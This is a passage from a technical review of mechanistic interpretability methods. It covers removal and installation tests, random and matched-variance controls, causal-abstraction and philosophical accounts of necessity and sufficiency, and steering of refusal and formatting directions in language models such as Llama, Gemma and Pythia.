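| Delete a random direction after every layer | 50 or 51 of 54 |
| Push against the lesion's own direction at one layer | 95% of attempts |
| Push along a random direction by the same amount | 91% of attempts |

Random directions did nearly as well in the first row, and 52 of the 53 answers in that row were scrambles. The row's near-perfect result is therefore not good evidence that these particular directions are necessary for aphasia-like speech. The paper calls undoing a lesion "easy but unspecific".

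These models were probably more sensitive to edits than intact ones. They had already lost heads, 101 in one case, and the search had trimmed each lesion until restoring any single head would lose the label. Still, researchers can make the same mistake whenever they check only whether a behaviour has disappeared, because a model that produces nonsense also stops declining questions or picking the right name. A better check is whether removal makes the model behave as it does on the comparison input.

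### A specific effect in the wrong direction

Worse performance after removal isn't always a sign of damage. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia-160M at an early stage of training, when it does worse than chance at indirect object identification. At that stage, it picks the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time.

One hypothesis was that the model wrongly favours a name because it registers that the name has appeared before. Dahiya and Blondin fitted a direction that separates repeated names from new ones at the second mention, then subtracted it in increasing amounts. The hypothesis predicted that accuracy would rise, but it fell to 29.0% when they subtracted the direction once and to 23.0% at four times that strength.

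The information about repetition seems to help the model slightly, contrary to the hypothesis. The controls suggest that the result isn't just damage from subtracting a direction, since performance barely changed after subtracting random directions, a direction at right angles to the fitted one, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels. It is unclear what uses the information, because the head that later does most to suppress the repeated name is almost inactive at this stage.

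The random control in another of their experiments is easy to misread. Replacing the whole activation at the second mention with one from a prompt that had a different name there raised the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name by 0.953. A random vector of the same length raised this difference by 0.920.

A random replacement erases the original activation as thoroughly as a natural replacement does, so both should help if something in that activation was causing the errors. Their similar results therefore don't make this an example of general damage. The random replacement does rule out the new name's information as the cause of the improvement. Deleting a random direction is a different control because it leaves nearly all of the original information in place.

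### Matching the size of the edit

An activation usually has only a small component along a random direction. If h has n numbers and u is a random vector of length one, the average of (u·h)² is |h|²/n. For an activation of length 12.1 with 8,192 numbers, deleting a random direction typically moves it by about 12.1/√8192 ≈ 0.13. Deleting a direction fitted to separate two kinds of input may move the activation much further. If that does more harm than deleting a random direction, the size of the edit could be the reason.

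A *matched-variance* control uses random directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the direction of interest, the unit vector v. The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so each control direction u must satisfy uᵀΣu = vᵀΣv. For example, suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis, 1 along another and 4 along v, with no correlation between the two axes. One control direction in the plane of those axes is (0.612, 0.791), because 9 × 0.612² + 1 × 0.791² ≈ 4.

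For mean ablation, the average squared size of the edit equals the variance of the projection. For ablation to zero, it equals the variance plus the square of the mean projection, so the control should match that total instead. Otherwise, a direction with a large, nearly constant projection could look more important than its control simply because deleting it moves the activation further.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, instead rescaled the deletion of a random direction until it subtracted a vector of the same length from the activation as the real deletion did. This matches the size exactly, but may push the activation further along the random direction than any ordinary input would.

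The same principle applies to attention heads. Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 heads that promote the repeated name in early Pythia-160M, and built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention patterns and outputs. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages improved the logit difference by 1.092, while doing the same to the control sets changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the improvement was 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best control set, so the evidence that these particular heads matter is much weaker in that model.

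### Other tasks and natural values

If an edit damages a model in general, it should also harm tasks that don't need the information under study. Mazaheri tested this in Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contained a table matching four languages to letters, followed by a short passage. The model had to name the passage's language, give the letter for that language, or say whether the passage contained a question mark. The edits replaced the residual stream with zeros, or with an average from other prompts for the same task, at layer 39 across 12 tokens near the end of the prompt.

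| | Name the language | Give the letter | Find a question mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited accuracy | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Replaced with an average | 38% | 84% | 100% |
| Replaced with zeros | 54% | 32% | 42% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Replacing the state with zeros reduced performance to about the level of guessing on the question-mark task, which doesn't need the language, so the losses on the other two tasks can't be attributed to missing information about language. Replacing it with the average hurt only the two tasks that need the language.

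The averages preserve whatever prompts for the same task have in common, probably including which question the model has to answer. Zeros erase that too. The question-mark task may therefore have failed because it lost a background condition, rather than because the zeros disrupted the model in some less specific way. Either would be an unwanted side effect in a study of how the model identifies languages.

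An average value can still be unnatural, for instance if a direction takes high or low values but rarely anything in between. Removal in Gemma's familiarity test uses a value from a matched input, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the result than it would be if the value were set to zero.

### A removal that passes the random control

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied requests that conflict mildly with a model's values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer. To find a direction for this behaviour, Jalal-Kamali took half of the requests at a time and subtracted the average activation where the model asked no clarifying question from the average where it asked one. He then deleted the direction at all 80 layers while the model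 responded to the other half.

| Clarifying questions | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction deleted | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction deleted | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The changes were also consistent across individual requests. In the second test, deleting the fitted direction stopped 18 clarifying questions and caused no new ones. Deleting the random direction altered the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies but hardly changed how often the model asked for clarification. The two fitted directions came from different requests but had a cosine similarity of 0.82.

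This is good evidence against general damage, but the random direction matched the original only in vector length, not in the amount of activation removed. Layer 40, where Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction, has the same dimensions and typical activation length as the example above, so deleting a random direction there would usually move the activation by only about 0.13. A direction with matched variance would be a stronger control. The counts also don't distinguish a useful answer from any other reply that isn't a clarifying question.

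The steering results make it even less likely that removing the direction changed the behaviour by damaging the model. Adding 12 units of the direction raised the rate of clarifying questions to 86%, and subtracting 12 lowered it to zero, while the replies stayed fluent and on topic. But the vectors added and subtracted were about as large as the activation itself, so these results are evidence that the direction can control the behaviour, not that it is sufficient to produce it.

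### Partial necessity

With the direction deleted, Llama still produced 9 and 5 clarifying questions, so most of the behaviour depends on that direction. Mazaheri reports a smaller partial effect and limits his claim accordingly.

In one experiment, the residual stream at layer 39 was copied from a prompt with a passage in one language into a prompt with a passage in another. Each prompt had its own table matching languages to letters. The model often answered with the letter that the second prompt's table gave for the first prompt's language. It chose this letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the other wrong letters, depending on how the prompts were paired. The letter wasn't in the first prompt, so the model must have combined the copied information with the second prompt's table.

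Mazaheri then repeated the copying with one direction deleted from the activation. The direction was Jᵀw, where w is the output weight vector for the new language's name and J is an estimate of the average Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer 39. Moving along this direction raises the name's score, as calculated before the model's final normalisation step.

| Direction deleted | Fall in the rate of the new language's letter |
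|---|---|
| New language | 11.3 to 19.3 points |
| New language, at right angles to the other 19 languages | 12.7 to 21.3 points |
| Random, with the same length removed | −1.3 to 0.7 points |
| Other languages, on average | −1.7 to 1.5 points |

The 20 language directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.50, so deleting one also removes part of the others. The effect persists in the second row, without that overlap, which suggests it is specific to the new language.

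Deleting the direction eliminated only 19% to 46% of the copied answers across layers 39 and 42 and three ways of pairing the prompts. Mazaheri therefore says that the behaviour "runs through" the direction, not that the direction mediates it. This limit is sensible because the surviving answers might depend on other directions, on another copy of the same information, or on later components that compensate for the deletion.

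Mazaheri deleted the direction from an activation he had just copied in, so the percentage measures how much of the copying's effect depended on that direction. The model's ordinary answers could depend on it more or less. Measuring this would require deleting the direction in an unedited prompt, or swapping only the projection onto it between two prompts.

To show that something is necessary but not sufficient, both results must also come from the same part of the network. Mazaheri applies the phrase to the process by which attention gathers information about the language at the end of the prompt. As evidence against sufficiency, copying 14 attention and feed-forward outputs from layers 36 to 42 together raised the rate of the new language's letter by only 2.5 points relative to the other wrong letters, compared with 42.5 for copying the whole residual stream at layer 42. But the main evidence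 for necessity comes from replacing the whole residual stream at layer 39, and that residual stream also passes the sufficiency test. Replacing only layer 39's attention output with an average lowered accuracy by 2 points on each language task, too little to distinguish from no effect.

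## What each pattern of results supports

A direction can pass both tests, only one, or neither. Each outcome supports a different claim and leaves different explanations open, so the most useful next experiment also differs.

| Outcome | Claim it supports | Main explanations still open | Best next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | The direction's value largely decides the behaviour, whichever input supplies the rest of the state | The model normally uses the direction, or the direction mixes a disconnected part with a dormant one | Repeat both swaps without the part of the direction that later components can't read |
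| Only installation passes | The value is enough to produce the behaviour in the comparison run | A second copy, a backup that switches on after removal, or a route the model doesn't normally use | Swap the whole state at the same site, both ways |
| Only removal passes | The behaviour in the target run depends on the value | The behaviour also needs another signal, or removal damages the computation | Install the direction together with its suspected partner |
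| Neither passes | Swapping this value alone, at this site, changes little | The model doesn't use the direction, uses it elsewhere, or spreads the signal over several directions | Swap the whole state at the same site |

As with the gate labels, the row a direction falls in can depend on the cutoff. Gemma's familiarity direction has a strength of 0.61 on the removal test and 0.27 on the other test, so it passes only removal if the cutoff is 0.5 and neither test if it is 0.7.

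### Reading the four outcomes

The agreement latents in Pythia-70M passed both tests. A misleading mixture could also pass both, although Che and Li point out that they edit the residual stream, where such mixtures are less likely than inside feed-forward layers. A direction can also pass both tests because it carries some other property that differs between the inputs. Checking this requires new input pairs in which the two properties vary separately.

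In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) required a circuit to pass both tests. They ranked neurons by how much each seemed to support subject–verb agreement, then looked for the smallest top-ranked group that scored at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, this group shrank from 42 neurons to 21 between training steps 8,000 and 18,000, while the model's accuracy stayed high.

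But their necessity and sufficiency scores don't correspond to removal and installation. The necessity score comes from replacing the neurons' activations with averages, and the sufficiency score comes from replacing them with values from the other sentence in the pair. In both cases, the rest of the state comes from the same unedited sentence. If half the edited sentences are singular and half are plural, the sufficiency score is the average of the installation and removal strengths. A group with a strength of 1 for either one and 0 for the other would then score 50%.

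When only installation passes, swapping the whole state narrows down the explanations considerably:

| Result of swapping the whole state | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Installing it has much less effect than installing the direction | The direction works through a route the model doesn't normally use |
| Installing it has a similar effect, and removing it eliminates the behaviour | The same activation holds a second signal outside the direction |
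| Installing it has a similar effect, and removing it changes little | The second signal is at another token, or later components compensate |

When a direction passes only the removal test, researchers may not know what other part of the model's state it works with. To find out, they could install the direction together with the whole state at one other token, trying each token in turn, and look for a combined effect larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

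If neither test passes, the model may still use the direction. Suppose a model declines a question when at least two of three signals mark the name as unknown. All three do so on the target input, and none do on the comparison input. Installing one signal in the comparison input isn't enough to make the model decline, and removing one from the target input leaves two, so the model still declines. Both strengths and the interaction are therefore 0, even though the signal would determine whether the model declines if exactly one of the other two were present.

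A small average change can also hide many individual changes. When Che and Li installed the unknown-entity latent in 148 questions, Gemma declined 13 that it had previously answered and answered 8 that it had previously declined. The number of declined questions rose by only 5, but 21 replies switched. Random edits of the same size would show how many switches to expect by chance, since small disturbances can alter some replies.

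### Association, control, sufficiency and use

Che and Li separate four claims that researchers often treat as one:

| Claim | Evidence that Che and Li ask for | Case where support for the previous claim didn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Association: the direction tracks a property | It separates new inputs, with the site and labels fixed in advance | |
| Control: editing the direction changes the behaviour | The predicted effect appears at a value the researchers have verified and compared with the natural range | Adding a direction that perfectly detected invented entities made Gemma decline less often |
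| Sufficiency: natural values reproduce the behaviour | Installation strength | The unknown-entity latent steered Gemma strongly but had an installation strength of 0.12 |
| Use: the model's own computation depends on the direction | The larger of removal strength and rescue strength | Llama's direction had an installation strength of 0.89 but a use strength of 0.26 |

The effect of a small swap is roughly the difference between the inputs along the direction, multiplied by how strongly later layers respond to changes along it. This helps explain why one claim can hold when another fails. Association concerns only the difference and steering tests only the response, but the effect of a swap depends on both. Installation tests the response in the comparison run and removal tests it in the target run, so neither result implies the other.

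It is safer to infer in the other direction, because strong evidence for sufficiency or use is also evidence of association and control, at least for the inputs tested. If swapping natural values has a strong effect, the values must differ between the inputs and later layers must respond to them. Che and Li describe each of the four claims as requiring more of a feature than the one before, but the last two have no fixed order. Gemma's direction, for example, has more support for use than for sufficiency.

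They define use strength as the larger of two uncertain estimates, which will tend to overstate the true value. Reporting removal and rescue separately is more informative.

### What theories of explanation ask for

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a causal model is a faithful simplification of a more complicated system. In the version set out in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a researcher proposes a high-level model with a few variables and matches each variable to part of the network. If the match is exact, intervening on a variable and intervening on its part of the network have corresponding results. Researchers test this mainly by swapping values between inputs, and they measure how good an approximation the high-level model is by the share of swaps whose results it predicts correctly.

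This requires both results to match the proposed model, but it doesn't require both tests to pass. A model in which one variable determines whether Llama declines predicts a strength of 1 for both installation and removal. A model in which Llama declines if either of two variables marks the name as unknown predicts 1 for installation and 0 for removal, which is much closer to Llama's results. But if the second variable is "everything else in the network", the model does little more than describe the four runs. To explain Llama's behaviour, researchers would have to find the second variable and correctly predict what happens when they swap it alone and together with the first.

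The philosopher J. L. Mackie required less of a cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains, he held that causes are at least *INUS conditions*, meaning insufficient but necessary parts of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can set fire to a house if something flammable is nearby and nothing puts the flames out. This combination is sufficient for a fire but not necessary, because fires can start in other ways. The short circuit isn't enough by itself, but the rest of the combination wouldn't produce a fire without it.

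Both mismatched outcomes can fit this definition. Gemma's direction may be one part of a combination that makes the model decline. Llama's direction seems to need only the usual background conditions to make the model decline, and questions about unknown names seem to contain another combination that is also enough. Failing one test is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a direction isn't a cause. But the INUS definition doesn't distinguish the two cases, and a researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know which one applies.

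### When two copies are each enough

Removal is closest to the *counterfactual theory* of causation, on which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example to show where this theory fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it without the other, so the shattering depends on neither throw individually. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

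Suppose a model has two copies of a signal, and either is enough to make it decline a request. Whether the model uses the first copy depends on what "uses" means. If it means that the behaviour would change without that copy, the model uses the pair but neither copy individually. The model may still use both copies if "uses" means that each one affects what later layers compute.

If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through empty air, only Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is called *preemption*, and Mueller places backup attention heads in this category. Researchers can distinguish preemption from overdetermination by recording what the second copy contributes before and after they remove the first. Its contribution rises under preemption but stays the same under overdetermination, where the output barely changes because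 either copy was already enough.

Mueller writes that ablation would find the first cause in a case of preemption but miss the second. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because a backup that restores the whole behaviour would hide the first cause too.

To avoid missing redundant causes, Mueller recommends including a component if either removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. Llama's direction would qualify under this rule but not under one that requires both results. The broader rule is better for finding candidates, while the stricter one is better for identifying the parts a behaviour most clearly depends on.

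Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions could be systematic. The bottle example can still apply to neural networks, even though their effects are continuous and the bottle either breaks or doesn't. Redundant components can each have small effects, and researchers usually apply a cutoff that turns continuous scores into a yes-or-no decision.

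It is less clear how often language models have two causes that are each sufficient on their own. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large model, and expected the effects of most overlapping causes to add together. The group of six neurons that promotes vowels after "an" in Llama 3.1 8B is close to an example, because either the layer-14 neuron or the pair in layers 5 and 12 can produce most of the group's effect, although preemption may also be involved.

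### Two proposals for clearer causal claims

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into the three levels of Pearl's causal ladder, from lowest to highest: associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

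In a case study on sufficiency and necessity, Joshi and colleagues describe researchers who find that patching some components changes a behaviour, then call those components "the mechanism", which suggests that they are necessary and that no others would have the same effect. They recommend running both tests as a practical step, but still place necessity on the highest level because it concerns what would have happened for a specific input and requires a decision about what to hold fixed.

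This is less of an obstacle in a neural network, where a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one value changed. The result is enough to answer the question for that edit but not to rule out other mechanisms, so the warning about uniqueness matters more.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers, with language models doing most of the coding. In 53.5% of cases, readers could take the wording to mean more than the method supported. Excusing some conventional phrases lowered this to 47.0%, and a repeat with one of the models and a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. The result depends heavily on how people interpret a few verbs. For example, the coding rules treat "encodes" as a claim at the highest level, but the paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Joshi and colleagues caution that the figures concern wording and don't show that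 the findings are wrong.

Supporters of *pragmatic interpretability* would object that success on a well-chosen practical task matters more than a correct account of the model's internals. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success on others only if the evidence rules out explanations that would fail on those other tasks. They cite probes that were trained on SAE latents and became unreliable when the inputs changed. Their reply is convincing for methods that developers will use on unfamiliar inputs, but less so for a narrow application that developers can test directly.

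Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise their argument as "Validation is not identification". A patching result shows that something changed, but further assumptions are needed to conclude that the proposed mechanism normally produces the behaviour. They list three for activation patching, and each can fail in a way that affects the two tests:

- The chosen components include every causal route. If they don't, a second copy can make removal look weak.
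- Patching doesn't activate dormant routes. If it does, installation can look too strong.
- The measure captures the behaviour of interest. A rate that levels off near 0% or 100% can create a disagreement between the tests.

Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, researchers should list their assumptions, describe what evidence would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

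Their evidence that papers don't already do this is limited. One coder examined 10 papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions. A second audit reports the same for 30 papers, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. Those coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

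Lin and Liu respond to three objections to their disclosure requirement. Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering, but they can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. Others think formal disclosure is premature, but the proposal doesn't require any particular causal theory. Still others worry that authors would copy standard lists without thinking. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers watch for this, but a list would be much more useful alongside an experiment that could show one of its assumptions to be false.

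### An order for the tests

The following order starts with the comparison that everything else depends on, then looks for reasons the result might be misleading:

1. Swap the direction's value both ways on the same pairs and score both edits on the same scale, preferably a continuous one. Calculate the interaction for each pair.
2. Check that the edited values fall within the natural range.
3. Train a new probe after removal to see whether the information is still there.
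4. Widen the removal to later tokens and layers.
5. Repeat the edits with random directions that match the original in variance or in the size of the edit.
6. Swap the whole state at the same site and compare the effects.
7. Make an earlier edit that changes the behaviour, then restore the direction to see how much of the behaviour returns.

Random controls can make a strong result more convincing. Che and Li compared the agreement latents with random sets of equal size, matched for how often the latents fire. Editing the random sets changed the logit difference by only 0.28 to 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. The edit to the agreement latents was about twice as large as the random edits, which is far too little to explain the difference in effect.

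Rescue comes last because it requires a suitable earlier edit, but it can correct the mistake of inferring a causal chain from two separate causal links. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save him. Similarly, in Gemma, the edit at layer 8 changes the layer-15 familiarity direction, and the behaviour depends on that direction, but the rescue test showed that the edit works mostly through other routes.

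Che and Li's experiments on Llama's familiarity direction cover most of the first two steps and the last. For those steps, the experiments mainly lack a continuous score for each question.

Swapping the whole state would be the most useful remaining step, because it could show whether installation relies on an unusual route. Researchers looking for a second copy would do better to probe and edit later tokens than to train a new linear probe at the name.

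The evidence so far supports this claim:

In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, setting the value along the familiarity direction at the last token of a known name to that of an unknown name reproduces about 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declines. Making the opposite change in questions about unknown names removes about 7% of that difference. Changing the direction at this site can therefore make the model decline, but the model's usual declining depends little on it. The gap could arise because a second signal also makes the model decline, because later computation compensates for the change, or because the first intervention acts through a route the model does not normally use.

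The results don't justify saying that Llama declines *because of* this direction. They also don't show that the direction plays no part, since removing a redundant or preempting cause could have the same small effect.

### Steering, suppressing and explaining

A developer can use the direction to make Llama decline more often without resolving these questions, but it is almost useless at that site for making Llama decline less often. The relevant test is the one that matches the intended change, run on the kinds of prompts where the developer will use it. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that steering may require identifying only the group of directions that holds a concept, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements.

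Galeone and colleagues provide a clear example of successful steering. When prompted for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped its answer in the markers that display text as code. The researchers subtracted the output weight vector for the code marker from the one for an opening brace and scaled the result to length one. Adding 3.5 times this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers on every query, and all the answers were still correct and in valid JSON. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

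This is enough evidence for a developer who needs clean JSON to use the method, but it is weaker evidence about how Gemma normally chooses a format. The direction comes from the output weights, so moving along it favours a brace over a code marker almost by construction. A direction fitted to the model's activations with and without the markers was nearly at right angles to the one from the output weights.

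Steering was harder when the aim was to stop Gemma from making up answers about invented places and events. Galeone and colleagues built one direction for detecting such questions and another for refusing, again from output weights. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.12. They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and added 15 times the result:

| Questions | Unedited | With the rotated direction |
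|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible but false details | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real subjects | 0 of 55 wrongly refused | 1 of 55 wrongly refused |

This result is promising for reducing made-up answers, but it doesn't show that the rotation helped, because the test didn't include the original detection direction. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the original direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

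Explaining why Gemma makes up answers is even harder. Removing the detection direction barely changed the model's next-token prediction, but this doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. Galeone and colleagues removed it at the last layer, when no later layers remained to use it, and the model could have used it earlier. They propose that a tendency to copy the name in the question overwhelms the detection signal. However, they found that this imbalance was even stronger for real names, so it can't by itself explain why the model fails on invented ones.

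The angle between the two directions doesn't explain the failure either. In Llama 3.2 1B the directions were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.20, yet that model declined every question about an invented entity. Galeone and colleagues concluded that researchers can't predict from the angle whether steering will work, so they have to edit the model and measure what happens.
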